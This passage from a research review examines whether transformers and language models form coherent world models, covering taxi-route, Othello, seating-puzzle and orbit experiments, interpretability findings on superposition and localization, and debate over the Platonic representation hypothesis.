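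The random-walk model's map has streets labeled northwest that run east, and others that would need flyovers. About a fifth of the model's routes between these pairs of locations were invalid. To check whether occasional errors alone would distort the map as badly, the researchers randomly mislabeled turns in routes from the true map, at the same error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

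This comparison rules out stray misprints as the cause of the false streets, but the model could still have an accurate map and lose track of its position on it. Its next turns would then fit the wrong intersection, and the algorithm would have to add false streets to accommodate them. The picture is therefore good evidence that the routes don't fit one map, but weaker evidence about what is stored inside the model.

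### Detours

The researchers also tested whether incoherence matters in practice by forcing the models off their chosen routes. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
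|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The shortest-path training routes average about 38 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn affects roughly a third of routes. About the same share failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to ruin a route. The random-walk model was far more robust to detours, consistent with its better compression and distinction scores. Its share of valid routes fell to 0.51 when each turn had a 75% chance of being replaced by the legal turn the model ranked lowest, rather than by a random legal turn.

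Balogh and Jelasity found that, for provoking illegal replies from a chess model, choosing its lowest-ranked legal move was about as effective as moving at random. An opponent they designed for that purpose was much more effective. A model that handles Vafa and colleagues' detours may therefore still have serious gaps in its world model.

### The same game learned from champions and from random play

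Vafa and colleagues also ran their tests on the championship and random-game versions of Othello-GPT. They compared pairs of openings that lead to the same board.

| | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Valid games with 1% random detours | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Valid games with 10% random detours | 0.05 | 0.97 |

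The model trained on random games has the best scores in the study, so a small network trained only to predict the next move can pass the test. Othello-GPT relies on a great many local rules, but together they produce almost exactly the same predictions for different move orders that reach the same position.

The championship model's score of 0.00 is harder to interpret. It was trained on far fewer games than the other model, so the comparison can't show whether the kind of data or the amount made the difference. The test boards also came from simulated random games, which favors the model trained on such games. Like the shortest-path model, the championship model was also trained on data that encouraged giving legal but foolish moves a very low probability.

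### Seating puzzles for general language models

The taxi and Othello models each learned a single world from scratch. To test general-purpose language models, Vafa and colleagues used the three-seat puzzles described earlier, with clues such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". The state is the set of seating arrangements that the clues so far allow, and a new clue is valid if at least one of those arrangements satisfies it.

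The researchers could not read token probabilities from all of these models, so they asked the models after each list of clues whether a further clue was possible. The models could write out their reasoning before answering. For the compression test, the researchers tried five further clues on each pair of equivalent lists, and the model failed on a pair if its answers for the two lists differed on any of the five. For the distinction test, they measured only recall, because measuring precision would have taken too many queries.

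| | Solves the full puzzle | Compression | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5, 72B | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5, 110B | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Vafa and colleagues write that no model scored above 40% on compression, and in an appendix that none scored above 0.35. But their table lists 0.53 for the larger Qwen model. The highest score among the other models is 0.35, so the text may describe an earlier set of models.

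A model's success at the puzzle doesn't reliably predict its scores in the other columns. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but had a lower compression score than GPT-3.5, which solved 83%. But GPT-3.5 had the worst distinction recall, so its higher compression score may come partly from giving similar answers whatever the clues were.

These scores don't show why the answers disagree. A model that judged each further clue correctly 84% of the time, with independent mistakes, would give matching answers to all five clues for about 21% of pairs, which is GPT-4's score. GPT-4 may therefore have misjudged about one clue in six at random, rather than forming stable but conflicting representations of the seating. Its answers still don't fit a single world, but more reliable reasoning about each clue could fix that without changing how the model represents the arrangements.

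### Do larger models do better on these tests?

The Manhattan results can't show whether scale helps, because Vafa and colleagues report only the better of two model sizes for each training set. The 1.5-billion-parameter model with a compression score of 0.50 and the 89.3-million-parameter model with a score of 0.10 were trained on different sets of routes. Another 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on noisy shortest paths, scored only 0.05.

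Later work on the random-walk data compares model sizes more directly and shows that a far smaller model can match or beat the original. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained an 88-million-parameter model by ordinary next-token prediction and got a compression score of 0.65. They found that performance was still improving after one pass through the data, which is all Vafa and colleagues had used, so they made six. The original score of 0.50 therefore came from a model that had not finished learning. Beckmann and colleagues scored the original model at 0.524 and a much narrower one with the same number of layers at 0.523. Neither comparison holds the amount of training fixed. Teoh and colleagues also raised the score by changing the training objective, as did *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction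 and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026).

Two pairs of the language models differ mainly in size, and their results conflict. The larger Llama 3 clearly beat the smaller one only on distinction. From the smaller to the larger Qwen 1.5, compression rose from 0.21 to 0.53, far more than chance would explain, while distinction recall stayed about the same. At 70 billion parameters, Llama 3 scored three times as high as Llama 2 on compression, 0.25 against 0.08. The preprint, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit*, included a version with five seats, on which the larger Llama 3 scored 0.10 and the smaller 0.14. The standard errors were so large that we can conclude almost nothing from this difference.

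All eight language models predate reasoning models, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the seating puzzles on models from 2025 or 2026, but researchers have adapted the idea. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) treats what a user wants as the hidden state and tests whether a model responds consistently to different prompts with the same intent. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) measures compression inside the network, as the overlap between the neurons active after two equivalent prompts. It concludes that transformers that write out their steps do recover the automaton.

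The closest test of current systems is *Grid-Bench* (2026), though it does not compare different histories that lead to the same state. Models have to give the complete state of a small world after a series of events. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got the whole state right 95% of the time after one event and 13% after 64. Every model tested sometimes got the state wrong for one history but right for a longer version of it. That would be odd if the models were updating a single representation of the world, since an early error should usually carry forward. But *Grid-Bench* queries each length separately, so a model could start afresh every time.

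## When a model has an accurate map but uses it unreliably

The impossible turns that Vafa and colleagues found in their Manhattan routes could come from an inaccurate map, or from the model losing track of its position on an accurate one. In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues examined the internals of the same 1.5-billion-parameter taxi model, trained on random walks. They found a largely accurate map and traced most of the failures to localization, the model's tracking of its current state.

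### The map inside the taxi model

Each layer of this model produces 1,600 activations at every token. To find how the model represents each intersection, the researchers averaged the activations over many visits to it and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave a direction in activation space. To read the taxi's position on a new route, they checked which intersection's average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method identified 99.6% of intersections correctly on at least 90% of visits, and the worst intersection on 78%.

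The researchers then tested whether the model uses this position, with a causal intervention called teleportation. They picked two intersections that were each one turn from the same destination but needed different turns. The prompt took the taxi to the first intersection. The researchers subtracted the first intersection's direction from the activations, added the second's, and checked whether the model now predicted the turn needed from the second. In the four-corner town, this would mean changing the encoded corner from the chapel to the school, so that a walker bound for the depot goes north instead of east. In 200 test cases, the edit worked 93% of the time, compared with 8% for edits that used random intersections. In a larger set of cases covering 4,202 intersections, it worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections and more than half the time for 94.0%.

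Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the model represents the streets between intersections. In one test, they added the direction representing an intersection to the model's activations on a neutral prompt, supplied a turn, and measured which intersection's direction grew most at the next token. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested and in the top five for 93.3%. In another test, they used activations from ordinary routes to train a probe for each of the eight compass directions to predict where a turn that way would lead. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections held out of their training, compared with 0.03% for probes trained on shuffled answers. The first test's score may be lower because the neutral prompt supplies only one earlier position, while the model normally uses several. Still, the evidence for the streets is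 weaker than the evidence for the intersections.

Two separate mechanisms influence the model's turns. The direction for the current intersection makes legal turns more likely, and a "goal compass" makes turns toward the destination more likely. Removing the compass cut the share of the longest journeys that reached their destination from 94% to 23%, while more than 99% of turns remained legal. A model can therefore have an accurate map of the streets and still often fail to reach its destination.

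### From crowded directions to an illegal turn

The researchers identified 4,516 intersection directions in a layer with 1,600 activations, which has room for at most 1,600 directions at right angles to one another. The model therefore uses superposition, meaning that it stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and can interfere. It packs the intersections much more tightly than necessary. 244 dimensions contain 90% of the variation among their directions, and the average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbor's is 48 degrees. At that angle, a signal for one intersection also registers at about two thirds of its strength along the neighbor's direction.

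This does no harm as long as the signal for the true intersection is strong. Let *s* be the strength of that signal, θ the angle between the true direction and a wrong one, and *n* any other activity along the wrong direction. The wrong intersection looks more active than the true one if

*s* cos θ + *n* > *s*, or equivalently *n* > *s*(1 − cos θ)

It takes less noise when the signal is weaker or the angle is smaller. If cos θ is 0.38, the noise has to exceed 316 at a signal strength of 509, the level to which Beckmann and colleagues restored weak signals in some of their experiments. At a strength of 244, the threshold is only 151.

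The signal weakens when the taxi is far from its destination, especially if it has already made many turns. Training routes typically start 9 moves from the destination, but the routes that Vafa and colleagues used to reconstruct the map start a median of 32 moves away. Because the model imitates random walks, it wanders, and some of these routes are still far from the destination after 60 turns. Such situations are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. States with at least 60 turns taken and at least 20 still needed make up 0.1% of the states on training-like routes and 5.4% of those in the test, but they account for 57.4% of the illegal turns. Noise also grows with the number of turns taken. Why distance matters is unclear, though the effect seems to be learned. Changing only the destination, from a nearby one to a distant one, weakened the signal in 87% of cases.

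Once a wrong intersection becomes active, it makes the turns that are legal there more likely, and some of these are illegal at the taxi's true location. In about a quarter of the illegal turns, a wrong intersection represented by a fairly similar direction had become more active than the true one. In another 24%, the true intersection was still the most active, but wrong ones active alongside it added enough support for an illegal turn that the model chose it. In 29%, the true signal was so weak that a nearly unrelated intersection dominated. Another 16% happened late in a route, when a signal for giving up and stopping was also active.

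The researchers confirmed this account by inducing illegal turns: they took states in which the model had its position right, weakened the signal, and added noise. They also cleared the noise from states just before an illegal turn, which reduced the probability of illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending on the kind of failure. Similar interference might explain some of the illegal chess moves that Balogh and Jelasity provoked from models whose boards a probe could read correctly, but testing this would need a separate experiment.

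### How grouping by legal moves limits the damage

Most slips do no immediate harm. A mild slip usually leads to an intersection with the same legal turns, so the next turn is still legal. Manhattan's intersections fall into 104 groups with the same legal turns, and 91% of intersections have a direction closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing.

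The model may then recover, because it works out its position partly from its own recent positions. When the researchers erased position information from all the earlier turns of routes about 30 turns long, the accuracy of reading the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they kept that information for the last six turns, accuracy was 91.7%. One wrong reading among several correct ones may therefore mislead the model only briefly.

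But the protection covers only the next turn. Two intersections with the same legal turns usually lead to different places, so a model that doesn't recover will soon choose turns for the wrong neighborhood. Overlap can also be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, as "December" and "Christmas" do, activity in one can help a network reconstruct the other.

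### What the compression score was measuring

The same failures explain much of the model's poor compression score. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of equivalent routes, and in every pair the activations at the end of both routes identified the correct shared intersection. The 94 pairs that failed the test did so because of errors the model made later, when continuing the routes.

To check this, the researchers took 60 pairs of 12-turn routes and changed only the destination. When the destination was at most four turns away, the compression score was 0.983. When it was more than 60 turns away, the score fell to 0.167, and illegal turns rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. Because the routes were the same, the fall can't mean that the model had confused them. A high score can also mislead, as with the Connect-4 guesser. Very early in the training of a smaller model, compression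 was 0.404 even though only 1.8% of its routes had no illegal turns.

In their most direct test, the researchers added the true intersection's direction to the activations after every turn. Routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691. When three quarters of the model's choices were replaced with the legal turn it ranked lowest, successful detour routes rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The model can clearly do better with the map it already has, but the edit removed only about two thirds of the routes with illegal turns, a third of the compression failures, and a quarter of the detour failures. The edit strengthened the true signal without removing the noise, which may explain some of the remaining failures, as may gaps in the streets. The test helps identify the problem more than it solves it, since a program outside the model had to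 follow the route and supply the right position.

### A smaller model that drives better

Beckmann and colleagues ran the same tests on two smaller random-walk models from Teoh and colleagues. Both have 48 layers, like the large model, but only 384 activations per layer. One learned only to predict the next token, and the other also learned to predict its own next internal state.

| | Large model | Small model | Small model, also predicting its next state |
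|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens, counting repeats | 4.7 billion | 28.4 billion | 28.4 billion |
| Intersections read correctly on at least 90% of visits | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Teleportation works in most cases | 94.0% | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| Streets recovered by the probes | 89.2% | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Steps at which a wrong intersection is most active | 1.52% | 0.56% | 0.24% |
| Routes without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
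| Successful detour routes | 63.1% | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.556 |

The three maps are about equally good, but the small models lose track of their position less often and make fewer illegal turns. Without repair, the ordinary small model nearly matches the repaired large model on legal routes and beats it on detours.

The small models had six times as much training as the large one, so their better navigation may not be due to their size. Beckmann and colleagues also trained their own small model and tested it at intervals, which allows a rough comparison at similar amounts of training. Going by their settings, it had seen about 3 billion tokens after 45,000 updates. At that point, 87.0% of its routes had no illegal turn and 59.5% of its detour routes succeeded, slightly worse than the large model after 4.7 billion tokens. By the end, after about 20 billion tokens,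 the figures were 95.0% and 77.0%. Longer training could therefore explain the whole advantage. Isolating the effect of size would require training the large model for just as long.

A wider model has more room to keep its representations of intersections apart, but the large model spread them only slightly further than the ordinary small one. The average angle between nearest neighbors was 48 degrees in the large model and 47 in the small one, and the representations took up 244 and 210 dimensions, respectively. The model that also predicts its next state loses track of its location least often, even though it packs the representations more tightly, at 42 degrees.

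The small model's training run also shows the order in which its abilities appeared:

| Training updates | 1,500 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections whose directions encode exactly the right legal turns | 87% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Typical error of the goal compass | 25° | 19° | 19° | 18° |
| Intersections read correctly on at least 90% of visits | 9% | 71% | 98% | 99.6% |
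| Streets recovered by the probes | 21% | 59% | 75% | 83% |
| Routes without an illegal turn | 3% | 49% | 87% | 95% |
| Compression | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

The model learned legal turns and the goal compass first. It seems to have grouped intersections by their legal turns before it could tell apart those within a group. Its routes were still very poor then and improved only as localization did, which fits the explanation of the failures. They also kept improving after nearly all intersections could be read reliably. This is a single run, so the order might differ in other models.

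### Does a map the model can't rely on count as coherent?

The random-walk model is only partly coherent by the definition used here. Its representations come close to fitting a single city, but its answers do not, because it often allows different continuations after two routes to the same place.

Whether this is a fault in the world model depends on what the term means. If it means a stored map, the fault is in the separate mechanism that locates the taxi on that map. But Vafa, Chang and colleagues treat a world model as a mapping from inputs to states, and by that definition a model that assigns a route to the wrong intersection has a faulty world model. Beckmann and colleagues would rather study the separate abilities involved than ask whether a model "has a world model".

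Under either description, the model can direct a passenger down a street that doesn't exist. The difference matters for predicting whether the problem will go away, because a weak position signal should be easier to fix than thousands of wrong streets. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on long routes that are still far from their destination, though they did not try it.

Some of the evidence for the map, including the nearly perfect sets of legal turns, is weaker because it comes from activations averaged over many visits, which removes noise present on every real route. The diagnosis of an accurate map used unreliably also doesn't extend to the taxi models trained on shortest paths. The same method read only 12.7% of intersections reliably in the model trained on exact shortest paths and 17.1% in the noisy version, and the probes recovered less than a quarter of the streets in either.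 A trained probe did considerably better on the shortest-path model, so this method understates what that model encodes, but both models still seem to have poor maps as well as poor localization.

### Interference and unused information in language models

Overlap also predicts errors in general-purpose language models. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied questions that combine two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They included only questions for which the model could answer both components separately, so any failure lay in combining them. The more the model's activations for the two components overlapped, the more often it got the combined question wrong. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation between overlap and accuracy across groups of questions was −0.855, and models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters showed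 similar patterns. However, Lu and colleagues did not edit the overlap, so their experiments, unlike the taxi experiments, can't show that interference caused the errors.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for cases in which a model encodes the right information but acts against it. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, move through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They used probes to estimate which state the model represented, and inferred how much it valued each state from its past choices. The belief-action gap is the value the model loses by not taking the best action given those estimates. The gap was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after written reasoning. But the probes' accuracy at identifying the model's exact position fell from 34.8% to 13.1% after reasoning,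 so the improvement doesn't seem to come from a better representation of its position.

These numbers are weak evidence because the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new actions before reasoning, barely better than the 25% expected from a random choice among four. A simpler result is more convincing. While the model reasoned, Okcu and colleagues repeatedly asked it about its surroundings and checked which move it currently favored. It switched from a best move to a worse one in 161 cases, and in 66 of them it still answered all six questions about the current state correctly.

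*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an even larger gap in Emu3, a model trained on images as well as text. Probes could read the endpoint of a described walk from Emu3's activations with a score of 0.904, but the model correctly answered only 12% to 18% of yes-or-no questions about whether the walk returned to its start. Because guessing would score higher than that, Emu3 probably often gave no usable answer, so the result is weak evidence about how it uses a map. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that two robot-control models almost perfectly encoded which object they had been told to pick, but selected it unreliably.

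### Maps learned from a prompt

The taxi model built its map over billions of tokens. Lepori and colleagues tested whether language models can use a map they must form while reading a prompt. They assigned 16 or 25 unrelated everyday words to the places on a grid or a line. Prompts for grids listed the words along a random walk, and prompts for lines listed pairs of neighboring words. The prompts never described the layout, but as they grew longer, the distances between the words' activations generally came to mirror the distances in the layout.

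The researchers tested four open-weight models with 4 billion to 27 billion parameters. In the first task, the models had to name a word that could come next in the walk. They usually gave a valid neighbor when the walk was at the start of their own reply and they only had to continue it. They often failed when the walk was in the user's message, although their activations mirrored the layout about equally well in both cases.

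The second task added examples of an unstated rule, such as replacing each word with the word two places below it, and asked the models to apply the rule to a new word. The models did best on the smaller grid, at about 40%. When the researchers listed every word's coordinates in the prompt, some models scored above 75% on that grid, so those models could often work out the rule when given the map in writing. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert if it can be read from the activations but plays no causal role in the response, and they conclude that these maps were largely inert.

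There may also have been less of a map than the activations suggest. A model can find valid neighbors by copying a word that followed the current one earlier in the walk. To do this, it mixes information about the previous word into each word's activations, which could produce a map-like pattern as a side effect. Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, erased the part of the activations that contained most of this pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The probability the model gave valid neighbors fell from 89% to 70%, while erasing a random part of the same size had no effect. Disabling the 32 components most involved in copying reduced this probability to 28%, not far above the chance level of 19%. The pattern therefore matters, but the model relies mostly on copying.

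In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) also found signs of both mechanisms in this model. They gave it walks on a grid and walks on a ring, then computed the average difference between the activations from the two. Adding this difference during a walk on the ring moved the model's preferences 45% of the way toward the grid's neighbors, but it worked much less well for links that had not appeared in the prompt. Copying doesn't help with the two-step rule of Lepori and colleagues, because the walk never puts the relevant words next to each other. The open-weight models that Lepori and colleagues tested may have failed because their maps were too rough, and not only because the models didn't use them.

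Lepori and colleagues also gave the second task to four reasoning models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Some did much better than the open-weight models on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models scored close to 100% when the prompt spelled out the layout, so they could apply the rule. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, though the grading did not check whether they knew where each word belonged. Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the rule linked positions, improved their accuracy but did not make it perfect. The researchers had no access to these models' activations, so they couldn't tell whether the models had failed to form the map or failed to use it.

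Written reasoning had mixed effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro often did worse when the researchers limited it to 128 tokens of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash often did better with reasoning switched off, sometimes by a wide margin. Lepori and colleagues speculate that without written reasoning, Flash had to rely on its internal representation of the layout, which may have been more accurate than what it wrote down.

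## Whether learned structure carries over to new tasks

A language model with a coherent world model should be able to use it for new tasks, just as someone who knows a town's street plan can use it to answer questions unrelated to routes. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, by Vafa and colleagues, introduced the inductive bias probe to test for this ability.

### Scoring how a model extrapolates

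A few examples never determine the right answers for other inputs, so any learner has to favor some ways of generalizing over others. This preference is called its inductive bias. If a model has learned a world, it should favor answers that depend only on that world's state.

Let φ(*x*) be the state that input *x* leads to. To make a small data set D, the researchers flip a coin to label each state 0 or 1, and give the model the labels of a few inputs. They fine-tune a copy of the model on D and record its prediction m(*x*) for many other inputs. Then they start again with new coin flips and a new copy, 100 times in all. Two scores summarize the results:

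respecting state = how often m(*x*) = m(*x*′) when φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′)

distinguishing state = 1 − how often m(*x*) = m(*x*′) when φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′)

Both scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They resemble sequence compression and sequence distinction, but they measure what a model learns next rather than what it already predicts.

In the street-lamp task from the four-corner town, suppose each data set labels only "north" (the chapel) and "east" (the school). The model must then label those routes plus "north, east" and "east, north", which both end at the depot. A model that labels routes by their last word gives "north, east" the school's label and "east, north" the chapel's. Those labels are set by separate coin flips, so they match half the time. That is chance level, so the model scores 0 for respecting state. Five pairs of routes end at different corners. Two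 of these pairs share a last word and always get the same label, while the other three match half the time. The average match rate is 0.7, compared with 0.5 for a perfect model, so the model scores 0.6 for distinguishing state. A model that labels routes by their corner has no label for the depot, but if it picks one at random and gives it to both routes, it scores 1 on both measures.

Exact matches are rare when the answers are continuous quantities, so the researchers instead measure how well a model's answer for one input predicts its answer for another. They compare the result with that of an "oracle", a simple learner that has access to the true state.

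### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that orbits are ellipses. Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to other problems. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns a law like Newton's, which it could apply to other problems.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the standard design for language models, to predict the bodies' coordinates at regular intervals. In new solar systems, the model's squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

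The Newtonian state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small data sets whose outputs were simple functions of this state, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. The copies often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on the planets of our own solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the points. The predictions elsewhere were poor. Finally, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law says that F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The search returned

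F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂)

The search returned four other formulas for four other samples of the model's predictions. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers ran the search on an oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law all five times, so the search itself worked.

The experiment shows that the model failed to extrapolate by Newton's law, but I think Vafa and colleagues read too much into the formulas when they conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. All five samples came from one fine-tuned model and one test set, and a search for a short formula that fits inaccurate predictions can easily return a different one each time.

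The researchers gave a smaller version of the task to three general-purpose reasoning models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the forces at 10 of them, without labelling them as forces. Most of the predictions for the other positions were poor. Within one system, force times squared distance is constant, so a solver who thought of gravity would have needed only one of the 10 values. These models can state Newton's law, so they failed either to see that it applied or to carry out the arithmetic. We can't determine which from an experiment with five solar systems and no fine-tuning.

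### Positions on a line and boards in Othello

The team ran the coin-flip version of the test on two simpler worlds: Othello, and a line of two to five positions where a walker can step left, step right or stay put. They trained five kinds of network, and nearly all the top predictions were legal moves. On the line, scores fell as the number of positions grew, and the transformer did worst.

For Othello, the researchers compared each trained network with an untrained one that learned only the small new tasks. They also taught both versions a more natural task, saying which player has more discs on the board.

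| | Respecting state: untrained | Trained | Distinguishing state: untrained | Trained | Who has more discs: untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 76% | 79% |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 79% | 90% |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 75% | 96% |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 82% | 94% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 82% | 97% |

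The two probe scores suggest that training on Othello games gave the transformer no useful bias toward the board. The trained transformer was no better than an untrained network at treating games that reach the same board alike, and it was worse at telling different boards apart. But training raised its accuracy at predicting which player has more discs from 75% to 96%, and it also helped on two other tasks that depend on the board. The transformer must have learned something about the board that carries over to new tasks and that the probe did not detect.

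Vafa and colleagues argue that the probe predicts transfer. They combine its two scores into a ratio and report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between this ratio and performance on the three tasks, but these are absolute values. Recalculating the correlations from the published accuracies gives the same sizes with a minus sign, so networks with a higher ratio transferred worse. The untrained RNN accounts for much of this because its ratio is far higher than any other, but the correlations are also negative among the five trained networks alone. The probe may still measure something real about how models extrapolate, but these results don't show that a better score makes a model more useful for new tasks.

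The researchers then tested what the networks favor instead of the full state. Different Othello boards often allow the same next moves, and on the five-position line, the three middle positions all allow the same steps. In both worlds, all five networks were more likely to treat two different states alike if the same moves were legal in both. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves. When the team fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards were often wrong but still implied the right set of legal moves.

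### What a failed probe does and doesn't rule out

A network can group states by legal moves and still have a full map. Beckmann and colleagues examined a taxi model that did both. The Othello transformer scored 0.46, well above 0, so it partly distinguished boards with the same legal moves.

The coin flips also make the Othello test harsh. The test positions came from 210 different orders of the same ten moves, so many differ by only a few discs. A player might reasonably guess that two such similar boards have the same label, and would lose points for it.

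A more general objection is that fine-tuning changes what it is supposed to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and also trained a linear probe on activations from the model before it was fine-tuned. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the probe's force estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe of the raw coordinates. After full fine-tuning, the model's own predictions had a correlation of 0.05 with the true forces. Fine-tuning had weakened the model's encoding of speed and distance but not of mass. Internò and colleagues think the model was more likely to lose what it had learned because the fine-tuning data contained only one star mass.

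Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn a simulated supernova. A linear probe for energy had an average error of about 140%. Full fine-tuning cut this to 18%, presumably because it taught the networks the task from scratch.

These results show that a model can contain structure that it doesn't favor after brief fine-tuning. But a scientist who fine-tuned this model on a few known forces would still get bad predictions. The force that the probe recovered was also off by about 25% on average.

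Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the orbit model's trouble to how it receives its input. Vafa and colleagues had cut each axis into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. The tokens don't encode which bins are neighbors, so the model has to learn this from data, and it did so only roughly. A linear readout of the tokens' representations explained 86% of the variation in position, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, a model can't compute a force that depends on them. In small experiments, more data improved the model's map of positions, and using fewer bins helped most. Wider representations stopped helping beyond about eight dimensions.

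They then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding some noise to keep errors from building up. When the model could use only the last two positions, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). When it could use 100 positions, the probe recovered the force less well (about 0.9) but recovered the parameters of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). The second model had in effect learned Kepler's account instead of Newton's, and it made better long forecasts. It may be perfectly coherent, yet it would score lower on a test for the Newtonian state. The inductive bias probe measures only whether a model favors the description of the world that the researcher chose.

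Making a physical quantity easier to read from a model doesn't ensure that the model will use it, either. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained models of planets and pendulums with additional physical targets. Some of these targets improved the forecasts, but making a quantity easier to read did not necessarily make long forecasts more reliable.

### Do larger models converge on one picture of reality?

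None of these experiments compares model sizes directly, apart from the width of the representations in Liu and colleagues' tests. Two broader hypotheses lead to opposite expectations about the effect of scale.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. One suggested mechanism is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training a model on more tasks narrows the range of representations it can learn. If the hypothesis is right, a common world model should replace fragmented ones as models grow.

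The main evidence comes from pairs of images and captions. For each pair, a vision model's activations determine which ten other images are most similar to the image, and a language model's activations determine which ten other captions are most similar to the caption. The two lists overlap more when the language model is more capable.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some measures of similarity rise with size even for unrelated networks. Wider networks look more alike by chance when the sample is small. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, which tends to raise the best match, the score researchers usually report. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, so that the pairings were meaningless, and measured how similar the networks still looked.

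Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the language model's capability and a measure comparing the whole layout of the two representations fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and the overlap of nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models' representations increasingly match in which things are close together, but not in how far apart they are.

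In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute half of this, showing that the correction can erase a real trend when it is applied to the best match among many layers. When the layer was fixed in advance, similarity in overall layout still changed with language-model size after the correction, in the same direction as before, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) compares models by the shortest network of links that connects all the items, and finds that they converge on this too. But Shi and colleagues calculate that about 88% of the links that two models share join nearest neighbors, so this adds little to the earlier finding.

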